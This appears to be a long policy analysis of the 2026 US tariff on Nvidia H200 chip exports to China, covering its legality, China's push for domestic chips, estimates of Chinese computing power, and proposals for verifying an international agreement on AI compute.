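The tariff is based on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary finds that it is being imported in quantities or under circumstances that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging fees on imports.

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Court ruled that a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not authorise tariffs. It contrasted that law with Section 232, which it said does authorise duties. The decision helps the government defend the 25% charge because it is now hard to argue that Section 232 tariffs are illegal in general. It would have weakened any defence of the 15% charge, for which the administration had cited no tariff law.

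Challengers can still argue that this tariff does not adjust imports. The secretary had found that the United States makes too few chips and depends on foreign suppliers. A chip that stops briefly at an American laboratory on its way to China does not worsen that dependence, and it enters the country only because BIS requires it to. The administration exempted most of the imports that do reflect dependence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the law allows. Dong goes further and calls the charge a tax that the president created without Congress's permission.

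The government's best answer is that a company can avoid the tariff by making its China-bound chips in the United States, and more American factories would address the shortage the secretary found. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on tariffs, although the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling against deference to agencies may weaken that deference. The factory argument is plausible in principle but hard to reconcile with how Trump and Huang arrived at the rate. Teter said the stated reason for the H200 charge was to bring more money to the Treasury.

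### The constitutional ban on export taxes

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." This clause binds Congress too. Congress could amend ECRA or Section 232 to permit the charge, but it could not authorise an export tax.

The Supreme Court has read the Constitution's ban on export taxes broadly. It struck down a tax on bills of lading, the shipping documents that accompany every cargo, and taxes on marine insurance for exported goods, because these burdened the act of exporting. But it let the government tax the income of a company that mainly exported, since every corporation paid that tax. The government can also charge exporters for a service if the fee roughly matches their use of it.

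The 25% charge does not look like a fee for a service. It rises with the chip's value, although an expensive chip need not cost more to test than a cheap one. An independent laboratory also does the testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration does not appear to have defended the tariff as a service fee.

The government would probably defend the charge as a tax on imports, since customs collects it when a chip enters the United States and an American-made chip could go to China untaxed. Challengers would answer that courts look at how a tax works in practice, whatever it is called, and that a tax on chips brought in only to be re-exported works as a tax on exports.

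The Export Clause would have been less useful against the 15% charge on H20 sales, because those chips went to China from Taiwan and some court decisions suggest that the clause protects only goods leaving American soil. By sending the H200 through the United States, the administration could use a tariff law, but it also gave challengers a better argument under the clause. Dong writes that ECRA does not stop courts from hearing constitutional claims, so a challenger making this argument would not have to show a plain violation of a statute.

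On all three questions, the government relies on the possibility that the tariff applies to some chips not bound for China and does not apply to some that are. Customs records could test this. If every importer who has paid the tariff was sending chips to China, and no factory in the United States makes chips of this kind for sale in China, the government's distinction between the tariff and an export fee will look artificial.

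### Who could sue?

Nvidia and AMD could most easily show that the tariff harms them, but winning in court might leave them worse off. The Congressional Research Service notes that if a court struck down the charge, the government could refuse the licences. In the $30,000 example, Nvidia would risk $22,500 in revenue to save $7,500. Huang told lawmakers that he would like a lower rate but called the chance to compete in China "a big gift". He estimated that the market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year.

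Dong lists many other possible plaintiffs. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers face new competition from the H200, and American cloud companies may lose Chinese customers who can now buy their own chips. American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that receive the chips. Other buyers of advanced chips might face higher prices or delays. Dong argues that Trump would not have allowed the sales without the payments, so anyone harmed by the sales can blame the illegal charge.

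These plaintiffs would have trouble showing that a court could help them. Huawei would gain nothing from a ruling that cancelled the tariff but left the licences in force, since Nvidia could then sell more cheaply. American chip buyers would also have to contend with the exporters' certifications that sales to China cause no shortages at home. A plaintiff needs a harm that has happened or soon will, but Nvidia's outlook for the quarter after October assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

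Chinese buyers and American states have a different complaint, because the charge itself may cost them money. A buyer who pays more because of the tariff would benefit directly if a court removed it, but Dong thinks Chinese companies would rather pay than risk losing the chips. States lose tax revenue when the charge reduces Nvidia's income. If Nvidia absorbed $600 million in charges, a state that taxed a tenth of the company's income at 9% would lose $5.4 million. The government would answer that the state still collects more tax than it would without the sales.

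Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on 14 January 2026, alleging possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements to pay the government (Montgomery 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). They argued that ECRA forbids such payments, but they asked only for access to company records, which might support a later claim against Nvidia's directors. Winning the case would therefore not remove the tariff.

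### Does a price undermine the security reason?

Critics argue that the payment has no place in a security decision. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said of the H20 deal that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either". Paying the Treasury $7,500 doesn't make an H200 any less dangerous in a Chinese buyer's hands, and if the chip is safe enough to sell, BIS has no security reason to refuse a licence to an exporter who won't pay.

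Defenders can accept this reasoning and say that the charge was never meant to reduce the risk. In their view, officials first decide which exports are safe, and the Treasury then takes a share of a profitable trade, much as governments charge royalties for drilling on public land. BIS's rule gives them some support, because it sets conditions on buyers and testing and does not mention the 25%. Nvidia also made some licensed sales of the H20 without paying the 15%, so the payment cannot have been strictly necessary.

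The H200 decision fits this account less well. Trump announced the sales and the government's cut together, about five weeks before BIS published its security conditions. The safety of the approved exports is also in dispute. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said the approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies.

The fourth route in the table could be used to test the defenders' claim. An H200 made in an American factory would carry the same military risk as one made in Taiwan, but the government would collect no tariff on it. If BIS approved both equally readily, the charge would look like a separate fiscal benefit. If officials held back the untaxed chip or looked for another way to charge for it, they would be selling permission.

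A high enough charge could also reduce the security risk by reducing the number of chips that reach China, much as a tax on pollution discourages pollution. But the rate that best protects security may not be the one that raises the most money. Suppose Nvidia would sell 100,000 chips at $30,000 each under a 25% charge, and 40,000 at the same price under a 50% charge. The lower rate would raise $750 million and the higher one $600 million, so the Treasury would prefer the lower rate, even though it would send 60,000 more chips to China. BIS already limits the quantity directly by tying exports to sales in the United States, and such a limit doesn't have to give the government a financial interest in more sales.

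That interest could extend to better chips. Huang said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25% of sales of its more advanced Blackwell chips. In early December, Trump said he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia. Cameron cites a report that White House officials considered the idea serious. As a shareholder, the government would profit from Nvidia's sales to China even if a court struck down the tariff.

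## How does bargaining affect China's drive to make its own chips?

The US government can collect its 25% only on chips that China agrees to take, and in 2026 China took far fewer than Washington was willing to license. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Critics of bargaining say that Washington helps Beijing do this each time it stops and restarts sales, because Chinese companies learn not to rely on American chips. Officials who approved the sales argue that the sales keep China dependent on American chips.

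Beijing was pursuing self-reliance long before Washington traded away any chip control, so bargaining can explain only part of what has happened since 2025. Bargaining gave Chinese companies new reasons to prepare for cut-offs, most clearly in chip-design software. It probably also delayed American controls on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those chips give them far more computing power than the H200s that China has accepted.

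### Dependence, denial and on-and-off access

According to Rhodium Group, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the H20 sales to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and their software. Developers program these chips with CUDA, Nvidia's platform, and the more CUDA code they write, the harder it is for them to switch. If they keep buying from Nvidia, Huawei loses revenue that could pay for its next chip and customers who would find the faults in CANN, its much less mature alternative to CUDA.

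This kind of dependence may not last. Rhodium Group notes that Huawei was reportedly working on software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its Ascend chips. Huawei had already done something similar with phones, where its operating system ran Android apps for years while developers wrote new ones for a version that no longer needed Android. If the translation software works, code that developers write for Nvidia's chips today will also run on Huawei's.

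Supporters of firm denial accept that it gives China more reason to make its own chips. But they think Washington gains more from the years before China can make enough of them, when Chinese developers have too little computing power. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage the main obstacle to their progress.

Others think on-and-off access is worse for Washington than either steady sales or firm denial, because Chinese companies buy American chips while they can and use them in the meantime as they prepare for the next cut-off. Rhodium Group expected roughly this behavior in July 2025. It wrote that Chinese companies would use the H20 to build up computing capacity, but that their experience since 2022 would encourage them to keep investing in Huawei's technology too.

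### When does hedging pay?

Suppose a data centre full of imported chips is worth 100 to a Chinese AI company, and one full of domestic chips is worth 60. While imports continue, a data centre with 30% domestic chips is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, which is 12 less than one with only imported chips. If imports stop, a company that has only ever used American chips loses 80 while it rewrites software and waits for new suppliers. A company with 30% domestic chips loses only 20, because its engineers already know how to use them.

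If *p* is the chance of a cut-off, the company can expect 100 − 80*p* without domestic chips and 88 − 20*p* with them. The two are equal when *p* is 0.2.

| Chance of a cut-off | Value with imported chips only | Value with 30% domestic chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96 | 87 |
| 20% | 84 | 84 |
| 40% | 68 | 80 |

Under firm denial, the company would get 60 units of computing power. With a 40% chance of a cut-off, it hedges and can expect 80. On-and-off access therefore gives China more computing power than denial would, and gives Huawei more customers than steady sales would. Whether this is the worst outcome for Washington depends on what Huawei needs. If Huawei needs a large volume of sales to finance its chips, denial helps it much more than on-and-off access does, because it gets the whole market. If it mainly needs some demanding customers to help it fix its software, 30% of the market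 may be nearly as useful as all of it.

Either government can cut off Chinese companies' supply of Nvidia chips. If there is a 15% chance that Washington stops exports and, independently, a 15% chance that Beijing stops imports, the combined chance is about 28%. That combined risk justifies hedging, even though neither risk would on its own. Washington could therefore keep its policy perfectly steady and still fail to make Chinese companies depend on Nvidia.

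Companies also give up less by hedging as domestic chips improve. If those chips yield 80 instead of 60, the mixed data centre is worth 94, and hedging is worthwhile once the chance of a cut-off passes 10%. A company that starts using Huawei's chips because of one scare may have good reason to keep using them after the scare passes.

### Why a sliding scale rewards Chinese progress

Washington could try to avoid sudden cut-offs by letting its performance limit on exported chips rise with China's own technology. Nvidia would then always have something to sell, and Huawei would always face a stronger competitor. But, as Rhodium Group points out, this would reward China for improving its own chips. Suppose Washington allowed sales of chips 50% better than the best Chinese one. If Beijing funded work that improved the best Chinese chip from 60 to 80 points, the best permitted import from Nvidia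 would also improve, from 90 to 120.

A sliding scale would reward Chinese AI developers and the Chinese state for Huawei's advances, but each advance would bring Huawei a tougher competitor. It therefore weakens Huawei's commercial motive to improve its chips but strengthens Beijing's motive to pay for the improvement. Beijing's motive probably matters more because the industry receives so much state support.

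Some analysts consider Huawei's Ascend 950 chips roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). If Washington wanted the chips sold to China to stay better than Huawei's, it would now have to allow something more powerful than the H200, probably a Blackwell chip. Huawei plans to double computing power with each generation, with the Ascend 960 due in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). An export limit tied to Huawei's best chip would also double almost every year, even if Huawei could make only a few of those chips.

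Washington could remove most of this reward by tying its limit to how many good chips China can produce, or to how far a chip lags Nvidia's newest products. secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia is now shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, which puts the H200 two generations behind regardless of Huawei's progress.

### Design software and the H20

The 2025 curbs on chip-design software are the best evidence of how bargaining itself affects China's drive to make its own chips. CSIS found that Beijing's extra funding for Chinese software companies continued after the curbs ended. Washington had imposed the curbs as leverage, so it is hard to attribute the funding to the older chip controls. Still, such funding takes years to produce software that designers can use, and Beijing may only have brought forward spending it had already planned.

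The H20's history is more mixed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. After Washington allowed sales again in July, Nvidia earned only about $60 million under its new H20 licences, equivalent to 6,000 chips at an assumed $10,000 each.

Rhodium Group warned in July that American talk of getting China "addicted" would help those in Beijing who wanted self-reliance for security reasons. In August, Beijing told companies to avoid the chip, though demand had not fallen by 99% in a few months.

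But China's economic planning agency had already issued energy-efficiency rules for data centres in 2024 that technically barred companies from installing the H20. Beijing still let Chinese companies buy hundreds of thousands of the chips. The policy of replacing American chips therefore predates the halt and restart of H20 sales in 2025, though that episode may have persuaded Beijing to begin enforcing it.

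### How many H200s did China take?

CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers. The January 2026 rule limits sales to China to 50% of American sales, so China could buy about 850,000. AMD's comparable chip would raise the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. If BIS licensed every chip the rule newly allows, including older ones such as the H100, China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

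AsiaOne reports that by May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any. In July it also approved a unit of ZTE, which Trump had rescued from an export ban in 2018. The first small batches of chips entered mainland China in the summer.

| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| CNAS's estimate of the limit on sales to China | About 850,000 |
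| Approved, according to the licence records that a House committee published | Nearly 580,000 |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October, if all $2.4 billion came from H200s at $30,000 each | About 80,000 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August | About 20,000 |

On these figures, China took roughly a tenth of what the American limit allowed. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are close to the number listed in licence records as approved but not shipped, so that report may describe permissions to buy rather than chips in a warehouse.

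Beijing kept most of the Nvidia H200 chips outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Regulators said companies could ship them to Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* points out that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them.

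The companies evidently wanted more, since Beijing had to hold them back. In the example above, a company that sees only a 10% chance of a cut-off can expect 92 from imported chips and 86 if it hedges, so it will buy from Nvidia. Beijing also considers how the company's orders would help Huawei, which the company ignores. Lutnick's theory may therefore be right about Chinese developers and still fail, because their government decides what they may import.

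Beijing never formally banned the H200, relying instead on customs officials and informal advice to companies. CNAS compares this to China's fertiliser controls of 2021, when customs inspections let Beijing adjust exports from day to day. CNAS thinks the uncertainty over the H200 kept up demand for Huawei's chips and gave Beijing leverage before that spring's summit. It also left Beijing, like Washington, able to turn access on and off. China can use American chips for as long as Washington offers them, then cut them off once its own industry no longer needs them.

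This policy has limited China's supply of chips. CNAS estimated China's domestic production in 2026 at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. If Beijing had let companies buy up to the American limit, the country's supply of new chips could have more than tripled. Nvidia lost relatively little, since its licensed sales to China were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter.

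### Huawei's market share and its output

Nvidia has lost most of the Chinese market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it had about 95% before the export controls, a figure that supports his case against them. ABC News reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at 40% in 2025 and expected it to fall to 8% in 2026. Huawei had around 40% in 2025, and Bernstein expected it to reach about 50%. Huawei would therefore gain only about 10 of the 32 percentage points Nvidia was expected to lose, and other suppliers would gain the rest. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, names Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon among the companies gaining ground.

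Huawei's Eric Xu also says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). His claim relies on Huawei's own data, but it agrees with Bernstein's forecast.

Huawei makes relatively few chips despite its large share of the market. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, because Nvidia is growing faster. Huawei's new data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

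Even past production figures overstate what Chinese factories can make. According to CNAS, Huawei probably used the Chinese company Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million chips for its Ascend 910B from TSMC in Taiwan. The later 910C combines two of these chips, so the TSMC supply could in principle have covered all of the 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs that ChinaTalk counts as domestic. Rhodium Group reports that internal American estimates in 2025 put Huawei's capacity for that year at 200,000 Ascend chips, while outside estimates that included the TSMC supply reached 700,000 or more.

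Huawei is short of advanced chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Washington has not bargained over either. American controls keep Huawei from buying the latest high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei has designed its own for the Ascend 950 but has said little about how much it can produce. If these shortages are what limit Huawei's output, a promise of more Chinese customers won't soon lead to many more chips.

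That weakens part of the dependence theory too. A company that sells everything it can make loses few sales when Nvidia enters the market, though it may lose profit. The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%. That would have been harder if several hundred thousand H200s had been on sale in China. American exports can therefore reduce the money Huawei has for research, but they also give Chinese developers computing power that Huawei can't yet supply.

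DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train new models largely on Nvidia's chips, but DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei's share has grown fastest in running finished models, where switching is easiest because the work demands less of the software than training does.

### Where China's computing power comes from

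Firm denial is hard to test because Washington has never achieved it. In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up the chips that Chinese companies could use, measured in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak operations per second with those of an Nvidia H100. This measure ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20 for running models.

| Source | Median estimate | Range | What could restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
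| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | American licences or Chinese customs |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | American and foreign enforcement |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Controls on machines and memory |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | The American rule of November 2026 |

The total is about 2.8 million, and domestic chips provide about a third of it. A second ChinaTalk estimate, which worked backwards from what it takes to train and run Chinese models, gave nearly the same number. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk does not expect the total to be accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

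Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI made one estimate from evidence that chips were diverted from their legitimate buyers, and another from evidence about the vendors and brokers who resell them in China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figures overlap widely with ChinaTalk's. The Straits Times calls the smuggling of Nvidia's most advanced chips modest, which could be true of the current flow even if the total since 2022 is large.

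ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data to and from distant sites takes time. That delay should matter less than ChinaTalk suggests, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and a developer in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for the results. Rules about moving data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

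Despite all these sources, China has fallen further behind. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and their share had been shrinking. That figure leaves out smuggled chips. When Epoch AI used customs records to count chips by where they ended up, it put China's share since 2022 at about 10%, including domestic production, against 72% for the United States. Leaky controls seem to have slowed China relative to its main competitor, as supporters of denial predict, though American companies' huge spending on data centres would have widened the gap anyway.

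### What did bargaining add?

China's drive for self-reliance has older and larger causes than bargaining. China set up a national investment fund for chipmaking in 2014. ABC News dates the rush to replace American technology to 2019, when Washington began cutting Huawei off, and Rhodium Group says the controls of October 2022 greatly accelerated it. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell by 55 percentage points between the first chip controls and 2025, when the bargaining began, according to figures from Huang and Bernstein.

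It then fell by another 32 points in one year, if Bernstein's forecast was right. Bargaining may have contributed to this faster decline by making American supplies look less reliable, but Beijing was also turning imports away, and Huawei had a new chip that came close to the H200. Market shares can't separate these causes, but a comparison between products could do better. If Chinese designers' purchases of domestic design software rose more after July 2025 than their purchases of tools that Washington had never cut off, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the temporary ban's effect.

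The H200 decision probably did little to speed up or slow down China's drive to make its own chips. Washington let Beijing choose how many H200s to accept, and Beijing accepted too few to make China more dependent on them or to hurt Huawei's sales.

Bargaining probably did more for China's computing power by delaying other controls than by allowing H200 sales. Washington held back new restrictions on China for a year after the Busan truce, and Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's best chips in Southeast Asia throughout. ChinaTalk puts this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents, more than ten times the H200 sales of the August–October quarter. Not all of the capacity is due to the truce, since Chinese companies had started renting before it and the administration disliked the Biden-era rule that might have limited rentals.

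Renting chips abroad also made it easier for Beijing to refuse the H200. Chinese companies that could use Blackwell chips in Malaysia had less need for the older H200 at home, so Beijing could protect Huawei without leaving China's AI developers too far behind.

Chinese companies expected this arrangement to end. In early November 2026, after the scandal over Huang and a former executive of the cloud company Megaspeed, they hurried to reserve Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Traders inside China began to stockpile smuggled chips. Both groups prepared for a cut-off by securing more American chips rather than switching to Huawei. When buyers can stockpile, the threat of a control may increase the trade it is meant to stop.

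The rule that followed on 16 November covers nearly any AI data centre that serves Chinese companies, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that by 1 December Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments.

If BIS enforces the rule strictly, Chinese developers will lose their main source of advanced chips before Huawei can replace it. Beijing might then let in many more H200s, which would make the chip more useful to Washington in bargaining than it was in 2025. Or it might conclude from the rule that no American supply is safe, accept a few years of chip shortages, and put even more money into memory and chipmaking machines. Its refusal of the H200 is only weak evidence that it would choose the second course,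 because Chinese companies could still rent better chips at the time.

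## Would tradable controls help or hinder an agreement on AI compute?

If Beijing decides that it can't rely on any American supply, Washington will also have less to offer in a future agreement on the dangers of AI. Researchers have proposed that governments limit or report the largest AI training runs and let each other check compliance. No such agreement exists, so nobody can test directly whether the trade deals since 2025 have made one more likely. The available evidence covers how those deals worked, what the two presidents have said about AI, and which checks on chips are ready, but claims about what China would accept in return for chips are forecasts.

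### What an agreement might contain

Most proposals set a threshold for the number of calculations used to train a model. Officials can count chips before training starts, but they often learn what a model can do only afterwards. By 2024 a common threshold was 10^26 calculations. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips would reach it in about a month.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that each government require risk assessments, security measures and data-centre reports from companies planning large training runs. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check that governments enforce these rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips. In *Toward a Global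 Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt large training runs altogether, partly by using chips that stop after a set number of calculations.

These plans depend on a concentrated chip supply. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item controlled by the main group of nuclear suppliers has between six and 59 manufacturers. With so few suppliers, inspectors can register chips at the source and governments can withhold them from countries that refuse checks. The plans also assume that AI progress will keep requiring more computing power, and Belfield accepts that they would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed that.

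Export controls already help an agreement by limiting where advanced chips go. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that fewer governments have to take part if most advanced chips are in a few countries. But they write that strong controls and very good cybersecurity might make an agreement unnecessary, at least for a while, because the United States could then govern the most advanced AI through domestic law. A supporter of strict, non-negotiable controls could therefore see an agreement as a fallback.

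### Exchanging chip access for verification

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes hardware that could support an agreement on AI compute. A small secure processor beside each AI chip would report what the chip had done and, in some versions, block forbidden work. A protective enclosure would disable the device if someone tampered with it.

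A sequence built from these proposals might run as follows:

1. Washington and Beijing agree on a training threshold and on which chips count. Each declares the chips it already has.
2. Chipmakers enter every new chip in a shared registry, while inspectors watch the factories and test samples.
3. An international agency certifies each country's rules and inspects its large data centres.
4. Washington licenses a first batch of chips for named Chinese data centres. It licenses the next batch once inspectors have accounted for the first.
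5. Data centres log their chips' work, and inspectors rerun some of the logged jobs to check the logs.
6. If chips disappear or the logs prove false, Washington stops issuing licences. Chips with the secure processor could also stop working when their operating permission expires.

Inspectors would not have to see every calculation. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H200-hours, and a data centre with 100,000 chips has about 72 million hours available each month. If its operator can prove what the chips did for 95% of that time, the remaining 5% would take about 20 months to add up to one forbidden run. But ten such data centres working together could complete the run in two months, so inspectors would have to watch many sites at once.

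Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler safeguard of restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and only a slow link to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but they could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors had access to the building.

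China would also have to trust the secure processor. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest a joint design, or two processors made by rival blocs that must both authorize anything the chip does. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. They would have a 63% chance of detecting tampering in a batch with 1,000 compromised devices, but by the same formula less than a 10% chance if only 100 were compromised. A single compromised chip might be enough to steal a leading model, although a hundred are far too few to train one.

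### How far verification had come by late 2026

The most practical recent work is about enforcing American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten checks that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms, including several that a treaty would need. The table combines some of their findings.

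| Method | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a sample of chips through export documents | Partly in use; Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low | Smugglers can forge documents |
| Inspect data centres in person | In use; rated high | Expensive, and smugglers can install dummies |
| Demand that owners hand over randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours | Not in use; rated high | Needs a chip registry and secure places to receive chips |
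| Time a chip's replies to servers at known locations | Prototype on Nvidia's H100; rated high | Works only once the chip is running in a data centre |
| Recognise AI training from power and network use | 95% accurate where cloud companies cooperate, according to Ansari | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Count calculations securely on the chip | Needs 18 months to four years of development, then four years to spread | Does not cover chips already sold |

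The timing method relies on signals travelling through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Hong Kong is some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need about 26 milliseconds for the round trip to answer a server in Singapore. A much faster reply suggests the chip is closer. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and at most $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing a version for its Blackwell chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

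These checks suit export controls better than they suit an agreement with China. A timing uncertainty of one millisecond corresponds to about 100 kilometres, which is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not one Chinese data centre from its neighbour. Under an agreement, China would hold the chips legally, so inspectors would need to know which building the chips were in and what they were being used for. Avellar and Grunewald give none of their checks on how buyers use chips a rating higher than medium. Ansari also finds that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed.

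The methods are also one-sided. American officials or their contractors would check foreign buyers, who might have to deliver chips to an American embassy. Beijing would probably refuse this unless Chinese inspectors could check American data centres too. BIS also lacks the resources for this work, and Avellar and Grunewald say that even the $450 million the administration has requested for it for 2027 would not fully close the gap.

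Physical inspections could begin without any new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think they can often replace the missing hardware. But inspectors can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had filled a site with non-working replicas after sending the real servers to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Nuclear inspectors failed more seriously in the late 1980s, when they checked the sites Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme.

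### What Trump and Xi said about AI risk

Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). China did agree to buy American farm products and Boeing jets, as China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* reports.

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Washington kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). But the same officials discussed tariffs that weekend, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI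 exchange as part of the economic and trade consultations.

In Washington four days later, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that week. According to China's account of the talks, relayed in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. No public account says that Xi offered limits on Chinese AI in return for chips, or that Trump asked for such limits.

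The summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, in texts quoted by ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House announced the channel together with the summit's trade measures, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

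On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later, the day after BIS released its rule on overseas data centres, the round of talks promised for November had not yet taken place. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

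In 2026, talks on AI risk took place alongside talks on trade, but progress in neither depended on chip access. The incident channel shows that Washington and Beijing can agree on a small safety measure without a chip concession. It doesn't show that they could agree on training limits, which would require both to give up far more. They could easily link the subjects, because Bessent's department negotiates the trade truce, leads on the AI dialogue and helped to write the November chip rule.

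### How bargaining could help

China has no reason to accept inspectors in exchange for chips if it believes Washington will never allow the chips to be sold. That belief was reasonable until 2025, because the Biden administration refused to trade the controls. The H20 and H200 decisions are good evidence that a president can ease even a long-standing chip control within months. Supporters of an agreement can hope that a future president will do the same in exchange for a better concession.

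The H200 licences, with their checks on sites and remote users, also resemble the proposed exchange, and Chinese companies have accepted some chips on these terms. The terms do not limit what a buyer may train, and the exporter does the checks, rather than international inspectors. But the licences give BIS a record of who has the chips, which it lacks for smuggled ones. If the two governments later wanted a registry, licensed H200s would be among the easiest Chinese-owned chips to register.

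The November rule might have given Washington something new to offer China. BIS now reviews overseas data centres with large Chinese customers case by case, so Washington could license those whose customers agreed to limits and to inspections of their work. This would be easier to arrange than inspections inside China, because other companies own the buildings and other governments control access to them. Nobody has reported such an offer, and Beijing might see it as another attempt to hold China back.

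### How bargaining could get in the way

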